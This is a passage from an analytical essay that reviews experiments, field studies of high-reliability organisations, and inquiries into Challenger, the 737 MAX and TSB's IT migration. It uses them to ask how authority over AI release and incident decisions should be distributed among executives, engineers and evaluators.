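*The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, by See, Morrison and colleagues (2011), studied people who already had an opinion. Participants estimated a quantity, saw another person's estimate and could then revise their own. The researchers measured the weight on advice, which is how far the participant moved towards the other person's estimate as a share of the gap between the two. Someone who first guesses $30,000, sees $40,000 and settles on $32,000 has a weight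 of 0.2. When people cannot tell whose estimate is better, splitting the difference (a weight of 0.5) is usually a good policy.

In one experiment, 254 adults estimated the value of the coins in three jars. Before seeing advice, a third of them wrote about a time when they had power over others, a third about a time when they lacked it, and a third about their recent meals. The advice was the correct answer, rounded to the nearest dollar, though participants did not know this. Those who wrote about having power gave the advice a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.26 for those who wrote about meals and 0.28 for those who wrote about lacking power. Those who wrote about having power were also more confident in their initial estimates, which were no more accurate than the other groups' estimates.

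Power explains only a small part of why people neglect advice. People in the comparison group, who had just described their lunch, discounted correct advice by about three quarters, and feeling powerful increased that discount by less than a tenth. If the same holds in AI companies, engineers also discount other people's advice, so moving a release decision from an executive to an engineer would not solve the problem.

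The experiment on accuracy asked 126 undergraduates to estimate the tuition fees of seven American universities. This time the advice came from earlier participants and was sometimes wrong. Final estimates were off by an average of $10,015 in the group that had written about having power and $8,748 in the group that had written about lacking it. See and colleagues call this difference significant, but a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 9% of the time (p = 0.086), above the usual 5% threshold. There is better support for a second result, which compares each group with how it would have done by always averaging its own estimates with the advice. The powerful group did $1,542 worse than that benchmark and the other group $498 worse (p = 0.013).

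Evidence from real workplaces is thinner. See and colleagues surveyed 208 people who were about to start a business degree, most of them still in full-time jobs, and asked an average of four co-workers about each one. Co-workers rated people who reported more power at work slightly lower on taking advice, but the simple correlation was only −0.09 and not statistically significant. It became significant once the researchers adjusted for gender, how long the co-workers had known the person and whether they considered the person a good leader. Co-workers rated people they considered good leaders much higher on taking advice.

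Unlike an evaluator who briefs a chief executive, the advisers in these experiments were strangers who had no stake in the answer and no reason to fear the person they advised. See and colleagues also leave open whether power has the same effect on yes-or-no decisions, as many release decisions are, and on people who hear the advice before forming a view. The second question matters in practice because an executive who has already announced a launch date will have formed a view before hearing the safety briefing.

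### What the rest of the team leaves unsaid

Executives can only consider a warning if someone gives it. In *When Power Makes Others Speechless* (2013), Tost, Gino and Larrick examined whether a leader who feels powerful makes other team members say less. One of their three experiments closely resembles the problem of operational context, because each team member knew something the others did not.

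In that experiment, 144 people in teams of three tried to solve a murder mystery. They all read the same 45 clues, but eight more were each known to only one member, and a team was unlikely to identify the murderer unless its members shared them. In every team, one member first wrote about either having power or shopping for groceries. In half of the teams, this person also wore a name tag that read "LEADER".

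Among the teams with a named leader, 75% found the murderer if the leader had written about groceries and 25% if the leader had written about power. Team members estimated that leaders who had written about power did 42% of the talking and the other leaders 33%, which is an equal share in a team of three. Members learned an average of 4.2 of the eight scattered clues under leaders who had written about power, compared with 5.4 under the others.

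Without the name tag, the writing task made no clear difference to how many teams succeeded. Members still found the people who had written about power somewhat more domineering, but those people did not take over the conversation. Tost and colleagues conclude that team members give way only to someone with a formal position. If so, a chief executive who chairs a release meeting could silence engineers who would talk over a colleague behaving the same way.

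Another experiment had 20 teams of business students and undergraduates simulate an expedition up Mount Everest. Teams whose leader had written about power the day before achieved 59% of their goals, and the others achieved 76%. In the last experiment, 38 teams of four chose a chief financial officer, and the best candidate looked poor until the members pooled what they knew. Some leaders read a short note explaining that every member had something unique to contribute. Without the note, none of the teams whose leader had written about power chose correctly, compared with 56% of the teams whose leader had written nothing. With it, at least half of the teams in both groups chose correctly.

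These effects are very large for a few minutes of writing, and the samples are small. The gap between 25% and 75% in the murder mystery is a difference of six teams out of 24. The evidence that the note itself made the difference is also weaker than it looks from the percentages (p = 0.08). Team members estimated talking time from memory, and their estimates may partly reflect how much they liked the leader.

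Harvard Business School concluded in 2023 that Francesca Gino, the second author, had committed research misconduct in other papers, which Gino denies. Some of Gino's co-authors then set up Many Co-Authors, a project that asked all 143 co-authors to say who had collected the data for 138 joint papers. The project publishes their answers without checking them, so it cannot establish that the data are sound. It is plausible that a dominant leader hears less from others, but these three experiments should carry little weight until independent researchers have repeated them with larger samples and recorded conversations.

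### Trials in two governments

Two field trials changed who had authority among officials doing their ordinary jobs.

Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021), in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, ran a trial with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, covering 600 procurement officers in 26 districts. These officers buy standard goods such as printer paper for their own offices, but a separate accounting office has to approve the spending. Some officers received more authority, some received performance pay, some received both and the rest received neither. Those with more authority could make some purchases without prior approval, and the accountants could no longer demand whatever documents they liked.

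Giving officers more authority, without performance pay, reduced the prices they paid by 9%, with no loss of quality. The saving was larger where the accountant tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Performance pay had little effect, except where the accountant did not cause such delays. The accountants' control was meant to prevent waste and corruption, but it apparently cost more than it saved, mainly because some of them used it badly.

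This is good evidence from real officials spending public money that remote approval can do harm. But printer paper is an unusually favourable case for autonomy, because anyone can compare prices afterwards and an officer who overpays wastes only a small sum. After an AI release, it may take months to tell whether the decision was sound, and the worst mistakes could be irreversible. The finding about delay applies more directly to incident decisions.

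Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, studied pollution inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the regulator normally chose which factories to visit. They doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of factories and assigned the extra visits at random. Those factories' compliance with the pollution limits improved only slightly.

The extra visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose itself. Officials evidently had a good idea of where to look, and they concentrated their visits heavily on the factories they suspected. Half of the factories could expect less than one visit a year, while the ones that seemed dirtiest might get ten. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an inspection the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. That estimate comes from a model fitted to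 the trial's results and depends on the model's assumptions, unlike the finding that doubling inspections achieved little.

The trial in Gujarat supports giving discretion to people who know where the problems are. Those people worked for a regulator and had no part in running the factories, so outsiders can acquire useful local knowledge if they visit often enough. For AI, this suggests that requiring safety tests to be spread evenly across every model and every risk could waste many of them, and that outside evaluators may do better if they can follow up their own suspicions. Dropping random checks altogether would be a mistake, though, because an official who chooses every target could choose not to inspect friends.

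### From these experiments to AI decisions

It is hard to know how large the effects in these experiments would be in an AI company, where the stakes, expertise and amount of practice are different.

The students in Zurich earned an average of about 34 Swiss francs from the main card game, and their worst outcome in any round was to search in vain. The laboratory results cannot show whether higher stakes would make executives listen more carefully or strengthen the fear of regret that seems to have kept participants from delegating. They also leave out harm to third parties, because only the two players could gain or lose in the card game. A real executive may lose the company money by delegating too little, but delegating too much may endanger people who had no say.

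Expertise in the card game also differs from an AI executive's. A participant learned either everything about the cards or nothing, and always knew which, while an executive typically understands part of the evidence and may not realise how much is missing. The advice experiments come closer to this, since participants had their own opinions and could not tell how good those opinions were. But their sense of power came from writing about a memory. Someone who has run a company for ten years has had far more power and far more practice in judging advisers, and the two may have opposite effects on how they use advice.

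Executives' lack of practice is the difference most likely to make matters worse in AI companies. In the experiment in the table's fourth row, bosses delegated 37% of the time in the first five rounds and 49% in the last five, after they had seen some results. A company makes only a few major release decisions a year, with a different model each time, and if it cancels a release, it never finds out what would have happened. Executives may therefore act more like the bosses in the early rounds, who delegated less.

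A more direct experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give experienced executives and directors the files from past AI releases, add the engineers' unwritten background knowledge to a random half of the files, and compare the decisions. If the two groups made similar decisions, the loss of operational context as information passes up to senior decision-makers would matter less than critics of distant authority suppose. The experiment would separate the effect of missing information from the effect of rank, but it would not reproduce the pressure of a launch date or a chief executive's reluctance to be overruled.

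## Field studies of organisations doing hazardous work

The participants in most of the experiments had little at stake and little practice in their roles. In 1984, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, began studying people who had a lot at stake and plenty of practice. They looked for organisations whose daily work could easily kill people but seldom did, such as those running air traffic control, electricity grids and aircraft carriers. Researchers now call these high-reliability organisations. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, La Porte, a political scientist who had been a Marine Corps pilot, got the team aboard two US Navy carriers.

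### Who decides on a flight deck

Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, described operations on the aircraft carriers *Carl Vinson* and *Enterprise*, which they followed through training and across the Pacific. They concluded that probably nobody in the Navy knew every task involved in launching and landing aircraft safely. Manuals banned actions that had ended badly before but gave little help with making the whole system run well, which crews learned on the job. A computer system on the *Carl Vinson* would have worked as intended only if someone had first entered almost everything there was to know about running the ship, which Rochlin and colleagues thought nearly impossible. An AI company that tried to put all its operational context into a report for the board would face the same problem.

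An aircraft carrier has a steep hierarchy on paper, and the researchers found that it was often run by formal orders, as they had expected. Flight operations were much more collegial. Officers from different units settled the next day's flying by arguing in person and over the phone, and a superior imposed a decision only in the rare cases where they could not agree.

On the flight deck, even the most junior sailor could suspend flight operations without asking anyone, and had a duty to do so under the proper circumstances, because events moved too fast for an appeal up the chain of command. Superiors might later review the decision and even criticise it, but they did not punish a sailor for being wrong, and they often publicly congratulated one who was right. This is about as strong a form of stop authority as any organisation has granted. Rochlin and colleagues give no figures for how often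 sailors used it or how often they were right, so its contribution to the carriers' safety is unknown.

The crew also checked each other constantly. Each landing aircraft catches a cable, and separate teams in different compartments set the cables' four engines to suit the aircraft's weight and speed. Up to a dozen people listened in on the settings. By its 250,000th landing in 1987, after about a million settings, the *Enterprise* had no recorded case of a wrong setting causing the loss of an aircraft. The listeners followed the operation itself and knew what a correct setting sounded like, unlike reviewers who all read the same summary.

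A sailor could stop a landing, but that did not protect the crew from bad decisions about the ship's schedule. One carrier lost two weeks of pre-deployment training to cost-cutting and had to finish its preparations during a difficult exercise in mid-ocean. Rochlin and colleagues saw higher risks to the crew and equipment as a result. They also called the Navy a "can-do" organisation that is slow to admit it is not ready.

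### Deference to expertise

The organisational theorists Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), called this pattern "deference to expertise". In ordinary conditions, rank determines who decides. When someone notices something unexpected, whoever knows most about it decides, whether they rank above, below or level with the person who noticed it. Senior people keep their formal authority but hold back from using it. Once the situation is normal again, rank determines who decides, as before.

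Weick and Sutcliffe distinguished expertise from being an expert. A famous machine-learning researcher on an AI company's board is an expert, but on the night of an incident the engineer who changed the configuration that afternoon may have more of the relevant expertise.

The shift can fail if nobody recognises that the situation is abnormal, which may be hard when the early signs look like ordinary noise. It can also fail if a senior person won't let go, and the bosses in the card game often kept decisions even when giving them away would have paid. *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (La Porte and Paula Consolini, 1991) described how some organisations reduce this difficulty by preparing several sets of working relationships in advance. Staff follow rank during routine work, rely on skill when the tempo rises and switch to rehearsed roles in an emergency, so nobody has to negotiate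 who is in charge while the problem is getting worse.

Restarting operations also requires more knowledge than stopping them. A sailor needs to see only one hazard, such as a person in the wrong place, to halt a landing. Whoever resumes operations has to know that the hazard has gone and how the rest of the deck and the aircraft still in the air are affected. It therefore makes sense to let many people stop operations but only a few restart them.

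### Taking control back in a trauma unit

In emergency medicine, the senior person tends to take over when a case becomes urgent. In *Dynamic Delegation*, Klein, Ziegert and colleagues (2006) studied the unit that receives severely injured patients at a busy American trauma centre. They interviewed 33 staff and spent about 250 hours watching the unit treat roughly 175 patients.

Each team had three possible leaders: the attending surgeon, who was the most senior; a fellow, who had recently finished specialist training; and a resident, who was still in it. Only one was supposed to direct treatment at any moment. A senior doctor could hand this role to a junior one and take it back at any time, but a junior doctor could never take it from a senior one.

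In one case, the attending surgeon sat about eight feet from a car-crash victim while the fellow ran the team. When the patient moaned in pain, the surgeon went to the bedside, questioned the fellow, ordered tests and procedures, and sat down again, and the fellow was back in charge within minutes.

Senior doctors were more likely to take over when the patient needed immediate treatment to survive or had an unfamiliar condition. They were more likely to hand over when they trusted the junior doctor and were confident they could correct any mistake. Personality mattered too, and staff described some attending surgeons as micromanagers.

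In urgent situations, decisions moved down the hierarchy on the carrier and up it in the trauma unit, but in both places they went to someone who understood the danger and could act at once. An attending surgeon typically worked 60 to 80 hours a month in the unit, had done the resident's job and was often within a few steps of the patient. A chief executive who takes over an AI incident is also senior, but may have neither recent practice nor a direct view of what is happening. Klein and colleagues' findings therefore support senior control during emergencies only if the senior person has recent experience of the work and can follow events as they happen.

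In the economic models and the card game, subordinates put in less effort when a boss could overrule them. Klein and colleagues, however, saw little conflict when senior doctors took over from junior ones. The junior doctors had reasons to accept this, since they had come to learn, would leave within months and could expect to become attending surgeons themselves. None of these reasons applies to a safety evaluator whom an executive overrules the day before a launch.

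The nurses ranked below the residents but often knew more, and they would fetch the attending surgeon if a resident was making a serious mistake. Residents complained every month that the nurses had too much power, but the senior doctors took the nurses' side. The nurses could therefore get a warning past the resident whose work it concerned.

Klein and colleagues described how leadership moved within teams but did not compare teams that shared it in different ways, so the study cannot show that handing over and taking back control saves lives. They also showed 23 interviewees their provisional conclusions and asked whether these were correct, which may have encouraged agreement. About 40% accepted the conclusions entirely, and the others suggested changes.

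### Command at a fire

Fire services have more formal rules for transferring authority. Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts (2001), in *The Incident Command System*, studied a large fire department that used this system. The first officer to reach a fire takes command, whatever their rank. A more senior officer who arrives later can take over, but is supposed to get a briefing first, and everyone has to know who is now in charge. The commander adds positions for planning or supplies as the fire grows and removes them as it shrinks.

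Bigley and Roberts found that control over particular decisions also moved informally. For example, someone who knew more about a chemical at the scene could guide the response for a while without anyone's official position changing. Crews could improvise as long as they stayed within the commander's overall plan. If the plan was failing, the commander could pull everyone back and start again. Klein and colleagues note that Bigley and Roberts, like them, credited shared values and practised routines with preventing chaos in newly formed teams.

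The briefing takes little time and prevents a serious error. An executive who joins an incident call after forty minutes and immediately starts giving orders may repeat a step that has already failed. Under the fire service's rules, the executive would first have to learn what the on-call responder knows.

### Perrow's dilemma

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that any such arrangement could make the most dangerous technologies safe. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he classified systems by how complex and how tightly coupled they are. In a complex system, small failures combine in ways that nobody foresaw and operators cannot immediately understand. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow one another so quickly and with so little slack that a failure spreads before anyone can improvise a response.

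Complex systems need local control, because the people at the equipment must be free to investigate and try things. Tightly coupled systems need central control, because everyone has time only to carry out a prepared response, and improvising in one place could make things worse elsewhere. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argued that its managers cannot demand strict obedience and independent judgement from the same operators at the same time. Serious accidents in such systems are therefore rare but inevitable.

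High-reliability researchers have replied in two ways. Weick (1987), in *Organizational Culture as a Source of High Reliability*, argued that an organisation can centralise the assumptions behind decisions and leave the decisions to local staff, because people will act consistently even when alone if long training has taught them to see danger in the same way. La Porte and Consolini observed organisations that switched between hierarchical and collegial control, and so did not need both at once.

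I think neither reply fully answers Perrow.

 

Shared training works only if the shared assumptions are right, and they may be wrong in a crisis that nobody anticipated. Switching between modes also takes time, which a tightly coupled system may not allow. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, looked for evidence in the history of American nuclear weapons, which have never detonated by accident. *The Limits of Safety* (1993) documents a series of close calls, and Sagan argued that strong discipline and loyalty could lead military units to hide their mistakes.

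Perrow's argument is weaker where people can loosen the coupling. Rochlin and colleagues point out that air traffic controllers keep aircraft miles apart, well within the limits of what is possible. The right to stop has a similar effect, because it gives people time to find out what is wrong. An AI system that an engineer can switch off in seconds, with little harm to its users, is less tightly coupled than a reactor, which still produces heat after shutdown. The coupling tightens as hospitals or power companies come to depend on the system, because stopping it could then cause an emergency.

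### The problem of studying successes

The Berkeley researchers chose organisations that already had good safety records, which makes it hard to say which of the organisations' habits mattered. For example, the aircraft carriers let junior staff stop work, but if many organisations with poor records do too, this rule may have little to do with the carriers' safety. Researchers would need to compare organisations with good and poor records to find out.

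Flight Safety Australia cites Navy figures of 776 aircraft destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015, but those totals are not adjusted for the number of flights. Over the same period the Navy introduced angled decks, better landing lights and radar control of approaches, which may also have improved the carriers' safety record. The carriers still had accidents. The *Enterprise*, one of the two in the study, ran aground off San Diego, and Rochlin and colleagues thought an unusually demanding exercise might have contributed.

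The grounding also shows why success in one unit may not extend to the whole organisation. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book on this research, acknowledges that the original studies covered units within larger organisations and that these units were not necessarily representative. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticised both Perrow and the high-reliability researchers, partly for confusing reliability with safety. A crew can reliably set the landing gear on deck correctly while the ship itself is unsafe because it is heading for a rock.

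Carrier crews also get far more practice at landings than AI companies get at releases. On a busy day, a crew might set the arresting-gear engines for 150 to 250 landings, which gives many chances to notice bad habits. A company that has made 20 releases without a serious failure could still have a true failure rate of almost 14% per release, because at that rate 20 releases in a row would avoid one about 5% of the time. The flight deck is therefore a better guide to incident response than to release decisions, because staff deal with alarms often enough to get practice.

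### Staff who say nothing

Deference to expertise depends on people speaking up. Rochlin and colleagues rarely saw anyone aboard the carriers hoard information, and they thought hoarding was more common in many civilian organisations.

Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken's *Organizational Silence* (2000) offered a theory of why employees keep concerns to themselves. Managers who dislike criticism, or who believe that they know best and that employees mainly look after themselves, tend to centralise decisions and neglect ways of hearing from employees. Employees then conclude that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. Morrison and Milliken expected this to be more common in organisations with many levels, where senior managers seldom meet junior staff. The paper contains no data, but with Patricia Hewlin they later interviewed 40 employees from various industries, and 85% recalled at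 least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The sample is too small to establish how common silence is, and a single occasion in a career was enough for an employee to be counted.

James Detert and Amy Edmondson interviewed nearly 200 people at a large technology company. About half indicated that they did not feel safe speaking up, and they were more reluctant to offer ideas for improvement than to report problems. In *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), Detert and Edmondson used interviews and surveys to identify five beliefs that keep people quiet:

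- The boss will take a suggestion as personal criticism.
- You need solid data or a solution before you speak.
- You should not go over your boss's head.
- You should not embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Speaking up will damage your career.

People who held these beliefs more strongly reported staying silent more often. Many had picked them up without any bad experience with their current boss, so even a manager who is willing to listen may not hear about problems. The belief that people need solid data before speaking up is especially relevant to AI testing, where it could keep an evaluator from mentioning an unconfirmed suspicion.

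Surveys of AI workers are recent and provide weak evidence. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports a poll by Movchan Agency in which 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% said they had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing equity. The question also covered concerns about capability and accuracy, so the share who stayed quiet about safety may be lower than 82%. Polls on this subject can also attract people with a grievance.

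The financial motive is plausible even if the percentages are unreliable. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that employees may censor themselves if a release or a rise in the company's value rewards the whole staff. An engineer who delays a launch could then cost every colleague money. The paper also notes that confidentiality agreements may make employees afraid to talk to outside reviewers.

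Some AI workers do raise concerns, though often outside the normal channels. *Anonymous Sources*, published by AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, lists 16 disclosures about AI safety among 30 anonymous cases that AIWI selected from March 2025 to February 2026. Because the cases were selected, they can't show how often workers speak up, and people who go to outsiders may have tried their managers first.

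AIWI has also been recruiting employees of six leading AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, for an anonymous survey on what stops them from raising concerns. It worked with Coventry University on the questions, some of which test whether respondents really work at these companies. Such a survey could be most useful for measuring how often concerns never reach the decision-maker, because one engineer's silence is enough to hide a fault that nobody else noticed.

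## Inquiries into approvals that went wrong

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers who worked on the space shuttle *Challenger*'s booster rockets advised against launching the next morning because forecasters expected freezing weather. Their managers overruled them, NASA launched, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people aboard. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), usually called the Rogers Commission, reconstructed almost hour by hour who had known what.

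### What the launch officials did not hear

Each booster was a stack of steel segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between them against hot gas. Every joint had two rings so that one could hold if the other failed. By 1982, tests had convinced NASA that the second ring might not hold once the joint flexed under pressure, so NASA reclassified the joint as a part with no reliable backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle.

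NASA approved launches in steps. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, certified the boosters. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall centre in Alabama, reviewed the certification. Mulloy's office ranked below Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme from Houston, and Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at headquarters.

Reports about the rings lost detail as they moved up to senior managers. After a cold launch in January 1985, engineers found that hot gas had got past the first ring in two of these joints. Thiokol's 18-page analysis noted that low temperature made such leaks more likely, but by the time it reached the headquarters review in February, it had been cut to a single chart that left out temperature. In July 1985, after inspectors found a burned second ring in another type of joint, Mulloy imposed a formal constraint on launches and then waived it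 for six flights in a row. Neither Aldrich nor Moore knew that the constraint existed.

On 27 January, Thiokol's engineers presented their case by teleconference from Utah. Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, recommended not launching with the rings below 53°F, the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. Mulloy disputed the reasoning and complained that such a rule might delay the launch until April. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer and took thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, went over the evidence again with photographs and a sketch, but stopped when they saw they were not persuading the managers. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, told Lund to take off his engineering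 hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision, and Thiokol recommended launching.

Lund later told the Rogers Commission that the burden of proof had switched that evening without his noticing. Thiokol normally had to prove to Marshall that the boosters were ready, but this time its staff were trying to prove that the boosters would fail. Boisjoly had no figures for how much worse the cold would make the seals, only the blackened grease he had seen after the cold flight the year before. That evidence was enough to stop a launch if Thiokol had to prove the boosters were safe, but not enough to prove they would fail.

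The officials with formal authority heard none of this. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, had suggested alerting Aldrich, but Mulloy's boss, Stanley Reinartz, decided not to. At about 11.30 that night Reinartz and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich about the rough seas facing the booster recovery ships, but did not mention the argument they had just finished. Mulloy testified that the seals were a matter for the booster project, that the project had resolved it and that launching broke no written rule. The two men told Marshall's director about the argument at five in the morning, but he had no part in the launch decision and considered the issue closed. Moore, Aldrich, the launch director and the head of the Kennedy Space Center all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objection. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all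 the facts.

Aldrich did hear a different warning in person that morning. Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, was worried that ice on the launch tower might strike it. One of its vice-presidents remembered telling the meeting that Rockwell could not assure that it was safe to fly. Aldrich remembered that Rockwell would not give an unqualified "go" but had not asked for a stop. The Commission found Rockwell's advice ambiguous. The ice played no part in the accident, but Aldrich had been in the same meeting as an adviser who wanted to say no and had not understood this.

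### How the engineers got used to the damage

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the launch expecting to find misconduct, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. She changed her mind after reading the original documents in the National Archives, and her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision* gives a different explanation from the Commission's.

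Vaughan calls it the normalisation of deviance. The designers had expected no damage to the rings. When damage appeared, the engineers and managers responsible for the boosters analysed it, found a reason to consider it acceptable and flew again. Each decision built on the last, so the group accepted a little more risk each time without making a choice that looked reckless. In *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (1997), Vaughan describes how they saw the evidence at the time. Undamaged flights often followed a damaged one, which suggested that they had fixed the problem. The cold spell of January 1985 seemed exceptional for Florida. By the middle of that year damage was occurring on every flight, and they took this as a sign that the rings were behaving as predicted.

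Vaughan points out that the engineers who objected to the *Challenger* launch had earlier repeatedly recommended that NASA accept the risk and fly. In December 1985 Brian Russell, an engineer at Thiokol, wrote to the company's project director asking to close the seal problem, although nobody had a fix, and the director forwarded the request to NASA. Russell told the Rogers Commission he had done so "Because I was asked to do it." He said the idea had come from Marshall, which wanted old problems off the list. Marshall staff then recorded the problem as closed, by mistake according to Mulloy, so it did not come up as an open constraint when NASA reviewed the *Challenger* flight.

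Vaughan attributes senior officials' failure to intervene to what she calls structural secrecy, which she argues in *System Effects* did not require anyone to hide anything. People throughout NASA knew that the rings were eroding, but they depended on the booster team to tell them how serious it was. The launch review was open and adversarial, but it relied on the team's own analysis and so ratified the team's conclusion. NASA's internal safety staff could not run their own tests, and an external safety panel was independent but inspected only occasionally. NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003 after a similar history with falling foam.

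The Commission faulted Marshall's managers for keeping problems to themselves, and Thiokol's for giving way to a major customer. Vaughan concluded instead that the managers had followed NASA's rules and made a mistake. She argues that if they had believed the launch was unsafe, they could have used that day's afternoon launch slot, when forecasters expected 40 to 50°F. That was still colder than the engineers wanted. She also found that some engineers had favoured launching, but that only opponents were called to testify.

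A third inquiry, the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986), disagreed with the Commission on other grounds. It drew on the Commission's evidence and its own hearings. It agreed that Marshall should have passed on the engineers' concerns about the cold, but it considered the underlying problem to be years of poor technical decisions by top NASA and contractor staff, rather than poor communication. Managers at every level had received information about the faulty joint, and headquarters was briefed in detail in August 1985. The committee also complained that NASA circulated too much information with too little indication of what mattered.

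The Commission's explanation best fits the final night, when a clear objection stopped with managers below the people who could have acted on it. It fits the preceding years less well. The August 1985 briefing called for faster work on the seals but also advised that it was safe to keep flying, so sending the same advice to headquarters sooner would not have grounded the shuttle. Vaughan's theory does not explain everyone's behaviour. Boisjoly warned Lund in July 1985 of a possible "catastrophe of the highest order". Robert Ebeling, another Thiokol manager, thought the company should stop shipping boosters until it had a fix, and he told colleagues so, though by his own account "not to the right people".

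Nobody, near or far, had compared the temperatures of flights with and without seal damage, though this was the most useful evidence. Anyone at Thiokol, Marshall or headquarters could have done it in an afternoon. On the night before Challenger's launch, the managers compared only the flights with damaged seals, which had taken place at joint temperatures from 53 to 75°F and showed no pattern. The Rogers Commission added the undamaged flights. Seals in the type of joint that later failed had suffered heat damage on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, and on all 4 of the flights at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones only about once in 300 times. NASA had also begun testing these joints for leaks at a higher pressure in 1984, which made damage more likely. But in the 15 flights after that change, seals were still damaged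 on 2 of 11 warm flights and all 4 cold ones, which would happen by chance about once in 90 times. Both odds somewhat overstate the evidence, because the line between warm and cold flights was drawn after the accident.

### What the regulator knew about the 737 MAX

A regulator is further from the work than any NASA official was, because the product belongs to another organisation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers. It lacks the staff to check every part, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the FAA approved the first version of Boeing's 737 MAX on 8 March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed within about two years, killing 346 people.

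Both crashes involved MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing first described to the FAA a version that would act only in rare high-speed manoeuvres and could move the tail by no more than 0.6 degrees at a time. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees. MCAS relied on a single sensor and could act repeatedly. In each crash that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS kept forcing the nose down until the pilots lost control.

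The inspector general of the US Department of Transportation reported in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff had known about the new version of MCAS, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots would need told the inspector general that they had not. Boeing had presented MCAS as a small addition to an existing system, so the engineers had not singled it out for close review. Boeing also did not send them certification documents describing the change.

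Boeing also withheld information. It asked the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed on the understanding that pilots would hardly ever encounter the system. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training officials about the low-speed version of MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them, the chief technical pilot, of fraud in 2022. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds.

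The committee's final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), is the fullest official account. One of its five themes is "conflicted representation", the committee's term for the position of the Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA while Boeing paid them. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) notes that Boeing was under pressure to keep up with a rival Airbus model. In the economists' terms, the FAA had delegated to a well-informed agent with a strong bias, and had little idea how strong that bias was.

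More contact between FAA staff and the aircraft would not have been enough by itself. In a separate dispute over whether the MAX's rudder cables needed better protection from engine debris, FAA managers sided with Boeing against some of their own specialists. According to the committee's report, as quoted in Business Jet Traveler, the FAA missed its own opportunities to change the aircraft's direction. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, so politics may have influenced its tone, but the inspector general's account of who knew about MCAS supports the same conclusion.

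### The TSB board and its chain of assurances

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers in 2018, was still renting computer systems from its former owner, Lloyds. Its new Spanish parent, Sabadell, wanted to move it to a platform built by Sabadell's own technology company, Sabis. TSB's board approved the move, and the bank switched its customers over one weekend that April. The new platform failed under the load. Up to 1.9 million customers could not bank online, some for weeks, and the failure cost TSB £330 million, according to Lunn (2019), in *TSB board “lacked common sense” before IT meltdown*.

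The board hired the law firm Slaughter and May (2019) to investigate. The firm concluded that the platform was not ready for all of TSB's customers and that Sabis was not ready to run it. The directors had asked what the firm called "a number of pertinent questions" (quoted in Credit Strategy's *TSB IT system not ready for 2018 migration report finds*), but they had left out some common-sense ones. For example, when management postponed the original date, the new plan had TSB ready about four months late, although some parts of the work were as much as seven months behind. The directors did not ask how that could be right, though they needed no knowledge of computing to do so.

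Other facts never reached the board. The platform ran on two data centres, but the bank properly tested only one before the move. FStech's *TSB publishes damning IT migration review* reports that Sabis had recommended this to avoid interrupting TSB's cash machines. According to Scottish Financial Review's *TSB and parent Sabadell mauled by IT crash report* (2019), Paul Pester, then TSB's chief executive, said that if the findings were right, Sabis "rolled the dice" and the decision was kept from him and the other directors. Slaughter and May also criticised Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer, for not telling the board about shortcomings.

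Abarca had also relied on assurances. Sabis confirmed to him in writing that it was ready, based partly on confirmations from its own suppliers, several of which had only said that they expected to be ready. Few of the three or four organisations that signed off had checked. Each one, up to the board, trusted the one below it, much like the model in which a second reviewer simply follows the first.

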